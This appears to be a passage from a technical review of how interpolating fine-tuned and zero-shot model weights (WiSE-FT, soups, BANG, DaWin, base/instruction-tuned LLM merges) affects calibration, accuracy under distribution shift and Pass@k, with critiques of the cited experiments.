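ECE fell on every test set by more than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.004. Averaging weights can therefore improve calibration a little even when nearly all the weights come from fine-tuning. The mean ECE on the four shifted sets fell from 0.134 to 0.120, still well above the zero-shot model's 0.046.

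Much of this small gain came from higher accuracy. Mean accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 0.9 points and mean ECE fell by 1.4, so average confidence fell by only about half a point if every bin was overconfident. On the shifted sets of DomainNet, ECE fell by 2 points and accuracy rose by more than 3, which implies that confidence rose. Like soups, these moving averages did not consistently make the model less confident.

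These averages also include some of the zero-shot model, because Nam and colleagues started each one at θ0. On ImageNet they set λ to 0.9999 and trained for 50,000 steps, which leaves θ0 a share of 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. On DomainNet, with λ at 0.9995 and 5,000 steps, the share is about 8%. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the reference data, so the shares were larger if that checkpoint came before the end of training. The larger share on DomainNet may help explain why accuracy on shifted data improved more there.

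### Is it the zero-shot model's calibration or its different predictions?

Results from soups and moving averages suggest that most of interpolation's calibration gain comes from the zero-shot endpoint, but they do not show which of its properties is responsible. The zero-shot model is better calibrated than the fine-tuned model, and the two models' predictions also differ greatly. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by more than 14 points, so the two models must disagree on at least 14% of the images. Two fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed probably disagree much less.

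Averaging a fine-tuned model with another model could lower confidence simply because their predictions differ, whether or not the other model is well calibrated. To test this, one could average the fine-tuned model with an overconfident model that shares its starting point and whose predictions differ from its own as much as the zero-shot model's do. If ECE fell as much as it does with the zero-shot model, the zero-shot model's good calibration would not be necessary for the gain.

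Soups could also help measure how much the starting point contributes to calibration. Wortsman and colleagues interpolated soups back towards the weights from which fine-tuning began, which further improved accuracy on shifted data. A soup already averages out much of the variation between seeds, so any fall in ECE along this path would come mainly from moving towards the starting point.

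## Experiments that change the fine-tuned model's confidence

Changing one model's confidence before combining it with the other can test whether confidence affects accuracy. Experiments published in 2022 and 2023 made the fine-tuned model less confident, and the combined models usually became more accurate on shifted data. For CLIP models on shifted versions of ImageNet, the average gain was at most about 2 percentage points. A smaller mixing coefficient or a more accurate fine-tuned model could explain most of this gain.

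### Calibrated output ensembles

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined pairs of models with different strengths. In each pair, a "standard" model is usually more accurate on reference data and a "robust" model is usually more accurate on shifted data. For ImageNet, these were a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and the zero-shot model. The method has two steps:

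1. Divide each model's logits by the temperature that makes its average confidence equal its accuracy on reference data.
2. Average the two models' probabilities with equal weight.

Kumar and colleagues found each temperature by binary search, using only 500 labelled examples and no shifted data. Because they averaged outputs instead of weights, the two models could have different architectures.

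They tested 14 shifts. Eleven were natural, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and satellite data from Africa for models trained on other regions. The other three reversed a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds mostly appear against water in the training data and against land in the shifted data. On the natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble had the best mean accuracy on both kinds of data:

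| Model | Reference data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

Most of this advantage comes from combining the models. When Kumar and colleagues skipped the calibration step, mean accuracy over all 14 shifts fell from 74.7% to 73.1%. The 1.6 points that calibration added were also very unevenly spread:

| Shifted data | Gain from calibration (points) |
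|---|---|
| DomainNet (trained on sketches, tested on photographs) | 7.4 |
| Six other natural shifts | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Three ImageNet shifts and wildlife photographs, mean | about 0.3 |
| Three shifts with a reversed cue, mean | about 3.7 |

(The last two rows are estimates that follow from the reported averages.) For CLIP on ImageNet, calibrating the endpoints therefore made little difference.

On DomainNet, the robust model was more accurate even on the reference sketches (89.2% against 83.9%), so an equal average without calibration probably gave the less accurate model too much influence. Changing the mixing coefficient α could also correct this. When Kumar and colleagues left the models uncalibrated and chose the α that gave the highest accuracy on reference data, the ensemble scored 86.9% on the photographs, slightly better than the calibrated ensemble's 86.1%.

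For averages of logits, endpoint temperatures affect predictions only by changing the effective α, so calibration cannot beat the best fixed α, but it can help find a good one. Over all 14 shifts, choosing α by reference accuracy gave 72.1%, compared with 72.8% for an equal average of uncalibrated logits. For example, the fine-tuned model is much better on ImageNet, so tuning α there gives that model a large weight, and accuracy on ImageNet-R falls from 73.1% to 64.7%. Calibration uses the same reference data but doesn't weight the more accurate model as heavily.

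It is odd that calibrating on reference data should help on shifted data at all, because the models do not stay calibrated there. After temperature scaling, mean ECE was 0.016 for the standard models and 0.023 for the robust ones on reference data, but 0.113 and 0.068 on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the two models' logits are independent given the class:

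- If a shift makes both models overconfident by the same factor, the sum of their logits grows by that factor and the predicted class stays the same.
- If a shift removes the cues that the standard model relies on, its logits become equal and the robust model decides.
- If a shift reverses those cues, the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of the two models.

In the experiments, accuracy fell between the two models' accuracies on the shifts with a reversed cue. The first case matters most for interpolation because it means both endpoints can be badly calibrated on sketches without harming the average. Only a difference in their miscalibration can affect the average's predictions.

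With temperatures fitted on ImageNet, the more accurate CLIP model was also more confident on average. This was the fine-tuned model on ImageNetV2 and the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. On the African satellite data, the standard model was 6 points more confident than the robust one but about 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still slightly beat the robust model, 60.8% to 60.4%. An ensemble can therefore work even when the less accurate model is more confident on average, because its predictions depend on both models' scores for each image.

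### Output ensembles without calibration

Wortsman and colleagues answered that output ensembles can ease the trade-off between accuracy on reference data and accuracy on shifted data without calibration. In an appendix to the WiSE-FT paper, they averaged the logits of the zero-shot model and an end-to-end fine-tuned model, using different values of the mixing coefficient α. The output ensembles did well on both kinds of data, as did the weight averages, but took twice as much computation to run.

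The results of Kumar and colleagues support this reply. Their equal averages without calibration had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average of logits | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 68.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.5 | 52.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 40.5 | 52.1 | 52.0 |

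The average of logits and the average of probabilities both beat the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on three of the four test sets. On ImageNet-R, the average of logits was 4.4 points less accurate than the zero-shot model, while the average of probabilities matched it.

Overconfidence could cause that difference. With two classes, raising a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds about 4.6 to the gap between the two logits, but only about 0.01 to the preferred class's probability. An extremely confident fine-tuned model can therefore override the zero-shot model's prediction much more easily when averaging logits than when averaging probabilities. This suggests that the fine-tuned model's confidence can reduce accuracy, though a smaller α would also have reduced the fine-tuned model's influence.

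The two groups disagree less than it seems. Wortsman and colleagues varied α, while Kumar and colleagues kept the shares equal and changed the temperatures, which has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues still object that finding a good α may require shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and this loses little accuracy. For weight averages of ViT-B/16, the best single value, 0.40, raised mean accuracy on the five shifts only from 63.0% to 63.5%.

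### Fine-tuning with label smoothing and Mixup

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of confidence on weight averages. They lowered the fine-tuned model's confidence during training and then averaged its weights with the zero-shot model's, a method they call BANG, for "balanced averaging". They used two training techniques:

- Label smoothing changes the training target. With a strength of 0.10, the target probability is 0.9 for the correct class, and the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.1. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads each of the others by about 9.1. In ordinary training, a larger lead always lowers the loss.
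- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, so the correct target usually isn't certainty.

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with the same settings as Wortsman and colleagues. As controls, they also trained models on images that they had flipped, rotated or changed in colour. These changes did not reduce overconfidence, whereas label smoothing and Mixup reduced it on both reference and shifted data. Mean accuracy on the five shifted test sets was:

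| Training | Fine-tuned (%) | Averaged with zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Flipping | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Rotation | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Colour changes | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6 | 64.9 |

The averages with the less confident models were the most accurate, as expected if overconfidence were harmful. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, from 81.7% with standard training to 81.6% in the last row. In the controls, changing the training images alone did not produce the gain.

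They do not show that confidence is responsible, because the models trained with Mixup were also more accurate by themselves. The next table compares standard training with Mixup and label smoothing on each test set. Its last column gives the highest accuracy that Wortsman and colleagues found at any α between their standard fine-tuned model and the zero-shot model:

| Test set | Fine-tuned (%) | Averaged (%) | Standard, best α (%) |
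|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9 → 72.7 | 72.8 → 73.1 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.6 → 65.8 | 78.7 → 79.7 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.7 → 43.6 | 52.2 → 58.2 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 46.3 → 48.5 | 53.9 → 54.8 | 54.1 |
| ObjectNet | 49.6 → 52.2 | 57.3 → 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Mean | 53.8 → 56.6 | 63.0 → 64.9 | 63.9 |

About 60% of BANG's total gain comes from ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned model itself also improved most. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, BANG did no better than standard fine-tuning with a well-chosen α.

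The last column also shows the most that a better balance between the endpoints could achieve. If lower confidence helped only by giving the fine-tuned model less influence, its effect should resemble that of a smaller α. Even the best α for each test set raises the mean only to 63.9%, an increase about half as large as BANG's, so the rest of BANG's gain probably comes from changes in what the model learned. This comparison is approximate because, for whole networks, changing the temperature is not exactly equivalent to changing α.

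Nam and colleagues' results for Lipsum-FT showed that a more accurate, less overconfident fine-tuned model does not always produce a much better weight average. However, Lipsum-FT also keeps the fine-tuned model close to the zero-shot model, so there is less for averaging to combine.

Label smoothing without Mixup makes a cleaner test, because it hardly changed the fine-tuned model's own accuracy on shifted data. Lin and colleagues tried four strengths:

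| Smoothing strength | Fine-tuned, shifted (%) | Averaged, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.05 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.10 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| 0.15 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| 0.20 | 53.7 | 63.4 |

With strengths of 0.05 and 0.20, the fine-tuned model was no more accurate than the standard one, but the accuracy of the weight average rose by 0.6 and 0.4 points. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the fine-tuned model's confidence affects the average's accuracy.

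The effect is small, however. Reducing α from 0.50 to 0.40 gives 63.5% without label smoothing, and colour changes, which left the model overconfident, gave 63.4%. The figures for standard training come from Wortsman and colleagues' published results, so part of the difference could come from a different training run. Label smoothing may also have changed the encoder in ways that affect averaging but not the fine-tuned model's own accuracy.

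### Rescaling the fine-tuned weights

Lin and colleagues tried to separate confidence from the other effects of training by rescaling an ordinary fine-tuned model. Write V₀ and V₁ for the encoder weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and W₀ and W₁ for their classifier weights. The two experiments used these averages:

| Experiment | Encoder | Classifier | Accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
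| WiSE-FT | 0.5·V₀ + 0.5·V₁ | 0.5·W₀ + 0.5·W₁ | 63.0 |
| Rescaled classifier | 0.5·V₀ + 0.5·V₁ | (1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁ | 63.0 |
| Rescaled network | (1 − α)·V₀ + α·V₁ | (1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁ | 64.1 |

The researchers tried α = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and kept the best value for each shifted test set. They conclude from the 1.1-point gain in the last row that WiSE-FT benefits significantly from better calibration.

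That conclusion does not follow, because the last row is ordinary WiSE-FT with a different α. The formula applies the same α to all the weights, so every model in the search lies on the original interpolation path. Wortsman and colleagues' published results already include this experiment. Choosing the best of the same four α values for each test set in their results gives a mean of 63.9%, close to the 64.1% that Lin and colleagues found. Using one α for all five test sets gives 63.5%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from using a smaller α on every test set. The rest comes from choosing α separately for each one, which requires labelled examples from that test set.

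Lin and colleagues describe the experiment as dividing the fine-tuned model's weights by a constant, but the formulas for their experiments have shares that always add up to 1. Literally dividing θ1 by λ before an equal average would give (θ0 + θ1/λ)/2, where the shares add up to less than 1. The result would generally lie off the path and could behave differently in a deep network.

Rescaling only the classifier, which is closer to temperature scaling, had no effect. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the lower layers. In the simplified model behind their Proposition 4, an overconfident model has larger feature weights as well as larger classifier weights. A temperature can correct the classifier, but the averaged features would still be weighted towards the overconfident model.

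A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning hardly changed the classifier. If W₁ is close to W₀, then (1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁ is nearly the same for every α. Dividing W₁ by a temperature before averaging doesn't help either, because it mostly rescales the combined classifier, which lowers confidence without changing predictions.

A rough calculation suggests this is what happened. The zero-shot classifier has a vector of 512 numbers for each class. Wortsman and colleagues multiplied these vectors by CLIP's scale factor of about 100, so a typical weight has a size of about 100/√512, or 4.4. AdamW, the optimiser both groups used, usually moves a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.00003, about 25,000 steps could move a weight by at most 0.75, if every step went in the same direction at the full rate. Most weights probably moved much less.

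If so, the experiment barely changed the averaged model, so its null result is not evidence for or against an effect of confidence. Lin and colleagues would still be right that a classifier temperature cannot rebalance a weight average, but the reason would be that the two models differ mainly in their encoders.

Their explanation about lower layers could still be true, and one could test it by comparing the size of each encoder layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. But larger weights don't always mean higher confidence. CLIP's cosine similarities ignore the length of the image vector, so if the fine-tuned model still uses them, doubling the weights of the encoder's last linear layer would leave its confidence unchanged. The larger weights would still count for more in a weight average. An imbalance in the encoder could therefore exist in a perfectly calibrated model, and calibrating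 the model would not remove it.

### Which errors the average corrects

Lin and colleagues also looked at which images BANG classified better than WiSE-FT. They divided each shifted test set into four groups, depending on whether each endpoint was right. For each group they measured both endpoints' average margin, defined here as the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. (The earlier margins of Wortsman and colleagues were differences between logits and did not depend on the correct answer.)

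The most relevant images are those that the zero-shot model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. On these images, the zero-shot margin is always positive and the fine-tuned margin is always negative, so the sign of their sum shows which model is further from a tie. With standard fine-tuning, the sum of the average margins was negative, so the fine-tuned model was on average more decisive than the zero-shot model. With Mixup and label smoothing, the sum was positive on average.

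The averaged model also corrected more of these errors with BANG than with WiSE-FT. The fine-tuned model was wrong, and both the zero-shot and averaged models were right, on 10.6% of all images for WiSE-FT and 13.4% for BANG. These images make up about 23% and 31% of the fine-tuned model's errors.

This is consistent with BANG giving the fine-tuned model less influence. But reducing a model's influence should correct more of its errors and also lose more of its correct answers. Corrected errors rose by 2.8 points but mean accuracy rose by only 1.9, so all other images contributed 0.9 points less to the averaged model's accuracy than before. Some of that loss may come from images that only the fine-tuned model got right. The groups also changed, because BANG started from a different fine-tuned model.

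The change in margins is also weak evidence of a causal effect. Lowering a model's confidence usually moves its negative margins towards zero, even if its predictions stay the same. The sum could therefore have become positive whether or not the change in confidence improved the average.

Other results confirm that the fine-tuned model has too much influence on some test sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Lin and colleagues found that images that exactly one endpoint classified correctly reduced WiSE-FT's improvement over the better endpoint. All of the improvement came from images that both endpoints got wrong. In Wortsman and colleagues' results, the best α is also lowest on these two test sets, between 0.20 and 0.30. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2 the best α is 0.70, so giving the fine-tuned model less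 influence there would lower accuracy.

### Separating confidence from the mixing coefficient

A better experiment would compare whole interpolation paths. One could fine-tune several models with and without label smoothing, keep pairs with equal accuracy on shifted data, and measure each average at many values of α. The results could take three forms:

- If both paths reach the same highest accuracy, but the less confident model reaches it at a larger α, confidence matters only through the balance between the endpoints.
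- If the less confident model's path reaches a higher accuracy, label smoothing did something that no α can reproduce.
- If the two paths are the same, the fine-tuned model's confidence has little effect on weight averages.

The second result would still leave open whether lower confidence or some other change in the encoder was responsible. One could make the fine-tuned model less confident in several unrelated ways and see whether the average's accuracy depends on the fine-tuned model's confidence, regardless of the method. One could also train a model to be more confident without making it less accurate. If confidence matters, averaging that model with the zero-shot model should give a less accurate result at α = 0.5.

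Each kind of training would need several random seeds, because the differences for label smoothing are below 1 point. α would also have to be chosen by the same rule for every model, without using labels from the final test images. Otherwise the comparison would again mix the effect of a better endpoint with that of a better-tuned α.

### A mixing coefficient for each image

On a single interpolation path, the best α ranges from about 0.25 for ImageNet-A to 0.70 for ImageNetV2, so no one value suits every kind of image. If confidence shows which endpoint is more likely to be right, one could use it to set α separately for each image. *DaWin* (2024) describes such a method for weight averages. It measures each model's uncertainty by its entropy,

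H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. The method sets α from the ratio of the two models' entropies, then classifies the image with the corresponding average of their weights. It needs no labels and no tuned settings to compute the coefficient, but it has to run both endpoints as well as the averaged model.

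The justification is that a model's entropy correlates strongly with its negative log-likelihood. If a model's probabilities are calibrated for every class, the expected negative log-likelihood over all images that receive the same probabilities equals the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is then an unbiased estimate of the model's loss that can be computed without the correct label. *DaWin* thus offers some evidence that the endpoints' confidence carries usable information about individual images.

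However, a strong correlation within each model is not enough to compare two models. If the fine-tuned model is overconfident, its entropy will be too low on nearly every image, and the method will weight it too heavily, even if its entropy ranks its own predictions perfectly.

In the three-class example with zero-shot logits (4, 2, 1) and fine-tuned logits (2, 7, 1), the entropies are about 0.52 and 0.06. A simple rule that sets α, the fine-tuned model's share, to the zero-shot entropy divided by the sum of both entropies would give 0.90. Dividing the fine-tuned logits by a temperature of 3 raises that model's entropy to 0.72 and lowers α to 0.42, less than half its earlier value.

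Calibration can therefore affect accuracy more directly here than in ordinary interpolation. Changing a fixed α can often compensate for an endpoint's wrong temperature, but when α is based on entropy, a wrong temperature changes it by a different amount for each image. If all the test images are available at once, *DaWin* can add an offset for each domain to stabilise the coefficients. This offset might also correct for a model that is overconfident throughout a domain.

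*DaWin* also reports that interpolated models have lower entropy on average than the individual models, and that setting the coefficients separately for each image lowers it further. This seems to conflict with the estimate from Oh and colleagues' results that interpolation after standard fine-tuning lowers confidence on shifted data, since lower entropy usually means higher confidence. Differences in the models and data may explain this. Lower entropy is an improvement only if accuracy rises enough to justify it.

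To test whether calibration contributes to this method's accuracy, one could fit a temperature to each endpoint on reference data, use the corrected probabilities only to compute the entropies, and average the original weights as before. The endpoints' weights and predicted classes would stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from how well their confidence guides the choice of α.

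## Interpolation between base and post-trained language models

Language models show part of the same pattern. Here the zero-shot model corresponds to a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, and the fine-tuned model to a post-trained model, which starts from the base model and learns to follow instructions. Averaging their weights produces a model with lower ECE than the post-trained model on multiple-choice questions, and on some tests it is more accurate than either original. But most of the drop in ECE seems to come from lower confidence, which fitting a temperature could also achieve.

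To measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take the model's probability of producing each option next and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. The highest rescaled probability is the model's confidence in its answer. They then compute ECE as they do for image classification.

### Accuracy and ECE along the path

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged (that is, averaged) the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. They measured accuracy and ECE on three sets of questions:

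- MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question.
- GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- BBH consists of 23 difficult tasks, many of which need several steps of reasoning.

They also measured accuracy on hard mathematics problems and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

Their main results come from merges that follow an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but this hardly matters. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 at α = 0.5, the arc and the straight line both give an accuracy of about 44% and an ECE of about 0.27 on MMLU-Pro. These are the straight-line results for that model, with accuracy in per cent:

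| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | BBH accuracy | BBH ECE | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 34.7 | 0.046 | 54.3 | 0.022 | 19.4 |
| 0.1 | 43.0 | 0.078 | 35.6 | 0.093 | 55.8 | 0.032 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.1 | 0.178 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.266 | 35.2 | 0.274 | 61.7 | 0.147 | 46.4 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.353 | 34.6 | 0.371 | 62.6 | 0.203 | 55.5 |
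| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.431 | 32.8 | 0.476 | 62.5 | 0.259 | 75.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 33.6 | 0.597 | 63.3 | 0.325 | 77.1 |

On MMLU-Pro, every merge up to α = 0.7 is more accurate than both endpoints. The best, at α = 0.4, scores 44.2%, which is 4.4 points above the instruction-tuned model but only 1.8 above the base model. Hu and colleagues' headline gain of more than 4 points is relative to the instruction-tuned model. On BBH, no merge of this model beats the instruction-tuned one. On GPQA, the best merge leads by about 1 point, which could be due to chance because GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions.

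The MMLU-Pro result holds for the other Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models with full results, where the best straight-line merge beats the better endpoint by 0.6 to 4.9 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from merging. The Gemma-3 results fit that conclusion fairly well, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Merged models are rarely better calibrated than both endpoints. In the table, ECE rises with every step away from the base model. Interpolating CLIP likewise usually left ECE above the zero-shot model's. The clearest exception is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on BBH, where ECE falls from 0.049 for the base model to 0.017 at α = 0.1. That merge has hardly any of the post-trained model's ability to follow instructions, scoring 25% on IFEval against 81%.

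### Where the fall in ECE comes from

Adding ECE to accuracy, as for CLIP, gives an estimated average confidence on GPQA of 93% for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 12B and 39% for the base model. This method assumes that every bin is overconfident, which seems safe here because both estimates agree with the average confidences that Hu and colleagues plotted.

On MMLU-Pro, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces ECE by 26.7 points. Accuracy rises by 4.2 points, so confidence must fall by about 22.5 points. Higher accuracy accounts for about a sixth of the improvement, compared with about half for CLIP after standard fine-tuning.

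The size of the improvement is uncertain because of an odd jump in ECE between α = 0.9 and α = 1. ECE changes slowly on either side. For the same model on MMLU-Pro, Hu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.395 at α = 0.8, 0.431 at α = 0.9, 0.533 at α = 1, and 0.548 at α = 1.1, which is beyond the instruction-tuned model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 cuts ECE from 0.320 to 0.080.

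The path could really bend that sharply near the instruction-tuned model. But the jump would also appear if the merged models received different prompts, for example without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Testing conditions do seem to have varied somewhere, because at α = 0.6 the arc and straight-line merges of Qwen2.5-7B have nearly identical scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH but score 53% and 33% on IFEval. The template may not explain the whole jump, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat templates raised ECE by only about 0.03 on average.

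Comparing merges only with other merges avoids this problem. From α = 0.9 to α = 0.5, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3's ECE on MMLU-Pro still falls from 0.431 to 0.266, and accuracy again explains about a sixth of the fall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement on MMLU-Pro almost disappears, with ECE falling from 0.064 to 0.049 and accuracy dropping by about a point.

### Differences from the CLIP experiments

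The results can't show whether merging helps more under a shift. CLIP's test sets divide clearly into reference data and shifted data, but post-training covers many kinds of tasks at once, and none of these question sets is reference data in the same sense.

IFEval is the nearest equivalent to reference data, because it tests something that post-training is meant to teach. On ImageNet, the equal average of CLIP's weights (α = 0.5) kept all the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. The equal average of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 keeps less than half of what post-training added on IFEval. It also loses some of the safety training, as its score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, falls from 86 to 43, the same as the base model's. Someone who merges a chat model to improve its calibration therefore gives up much of what post-training was meant to add, and the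 CLIP results show no comparable loss.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

Hu and colleagues did not test temperature scaling. They argue that merging is preferable because temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and cannot improve open-ended writing.

The first is true but has no bearing on whether merging calibrates better. The second has some support, since *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes a fitted temperature as specific to its dataset and poor at transferring to others. But merging without labels, at Hu and colleagues' suggested default of α = 0.5, leaves an ECE of 0.27 on MMLU-Pro, and a temperature fitted on other questions might well do better even if it transferred badly. For the third, Hu and colleagues cite a test of varied writing in which merged models did well, but they compared those models with the two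 endpoints and not with a higher sampling temperature.

Because lower confidence accounts for so much of the fall in ECE, this missing baseline matters even more than it did for CLIP. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, do report all four versions needed for a comparison, fine-tuned and merged, each with and without a fitted temperature. Their fine-tuned models learned from their own correct solutions to mathematics problems, a method called STaR. For the merged versions, Yeom and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the best. The ECEs were:

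| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + temperature | Merged | Merged + temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.838 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.344 | 0.377 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.381 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.117 | 0.190 | 0.122 |

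With temperatures fitted to both, merging helps two models, makes no difference to two and slightly harms two. Temperature scaling alone lowers ECE more than merging alone in every row.

This is a weak test of merging because fine-tuning hardly changed ECE for most of these models, so merging had little to undo. The exception is Qwen-3-4B, whose ECE nearly tripled after fine-tuning. Merging lowered its ECE by 0.033 without temperature scaling, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling of both the merged and unmerged versions.

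Yeom and colleagues also defined confidence differently. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If "yes" is more likely than "no", no temperature can bring that probability below 0.5. Llama-3-8B gets about 13% of the problems right, so if "yes" were always more likely, its ECE could not fall below about 0.37, close to the 0.381 in the table. Temperature scaling therefore works poorly for the weaker models, and merging does not fix their calibration either.

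### When the base model is the worse calibrated endpoint

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every model they tested, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an average rise in ECE of about 0.13. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested models on classifying 500 requests by intent, found that the instruction-tuned model was better calibrated in three of eight base and instruction-tuned pairs. In one of the three, Qwen2.5-3B, instruction tuning lowered ECE from 0.220 to 0.085. For the same pair on MMLU-Pro, Hu and colleagues report a rise from 0.044 to 0.469. Which endpoint is better calibrated can therefore depend on the task and on how one measures confidence.

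Moving towards the pretrained endpoint should harm calibration if that endpoint is the worse calibrated one. Khan, R and P (2026) provide an example in *Altair-Nidhogg*, though with a small text classifier instead of a chat model. Their model, Laya, reads a text and chooses among described options. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% and lowered its ECE from 0.296 to 0.040. The halfway model kept most of the accuracy gain, scoring 89.6%, almost 7 points above the midpoint of the two endpoints, but it lost exactly half of the calibration gain, with an ECE of 0.168.

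Khan and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's stored temperature at every α. Fitting a separate temperature to the halfway model might have removed much of its calibration error. ECE was lowest (0.029) at α = 0.9, but the test set is too small for the difference from 0.040 to mean much.

### Pass@k and the diversity of answers

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, applied WiSE-FT to mathematical reasoning. They averaged a late fine-tuning checkpoint equally with an early one, in most experiments from after the first pass through the training data, so neither endpoint was the base model. Their main measure was Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is right. If a single sample is right with probability ρ, then

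Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

As fine-tuning continued, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The models had begun to give nearly the same solution every time. Averaging the early and late checkpoints gave a higher Pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar loss of Pass@k at large k in models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

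Variation in ρ between questions explains how Pass@1 and Pass@k can move in opposite directions. If ρ is 0.5 on each of two questions, average Pass@1 is 0.5 and average Pass@4 is 0.94. If ρ is 1 on one question and 0 on the other, both averages are 0.5, because more samples don't change the result on either question. For k ≥ 2, Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on average Pass@k that falls as the average error or the variance of ρ rises.

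Pass@k does not measure calibration, because it does not compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on every question and one wrong answer 0.8. Its most likely answer is always wrong, so its ECE is 0.8, but its Pass@10 is 0.89. Another model might put all its probability on the right answer for half the questions, and spread it evenly over a thousand wrong answers for the rest. Its ECE would be almost zero, but its Pass@k would be 0.5 for any k.

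Later work has also used averaging to make outputs more varied. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses WiSE-FT between Qwen3 base models and their post-trained versions as a baseline for exploring different solutions. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) presents another method for recovering varied outputs, which changes a post-trained model's weights without further training.

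Dang and colleagues also tested whether a higher sampling temperature could replace averaging. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied and increased Pass@k, but lowered Pass@1. In tests with Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics problems, no checkpoint at any of four temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6 reached the Pass@k of the final averaged model. A higher temperature reduced the variance of ρ but increased the average error, whereas averaging reduced both, so averaging did more than soften the model's outputs.

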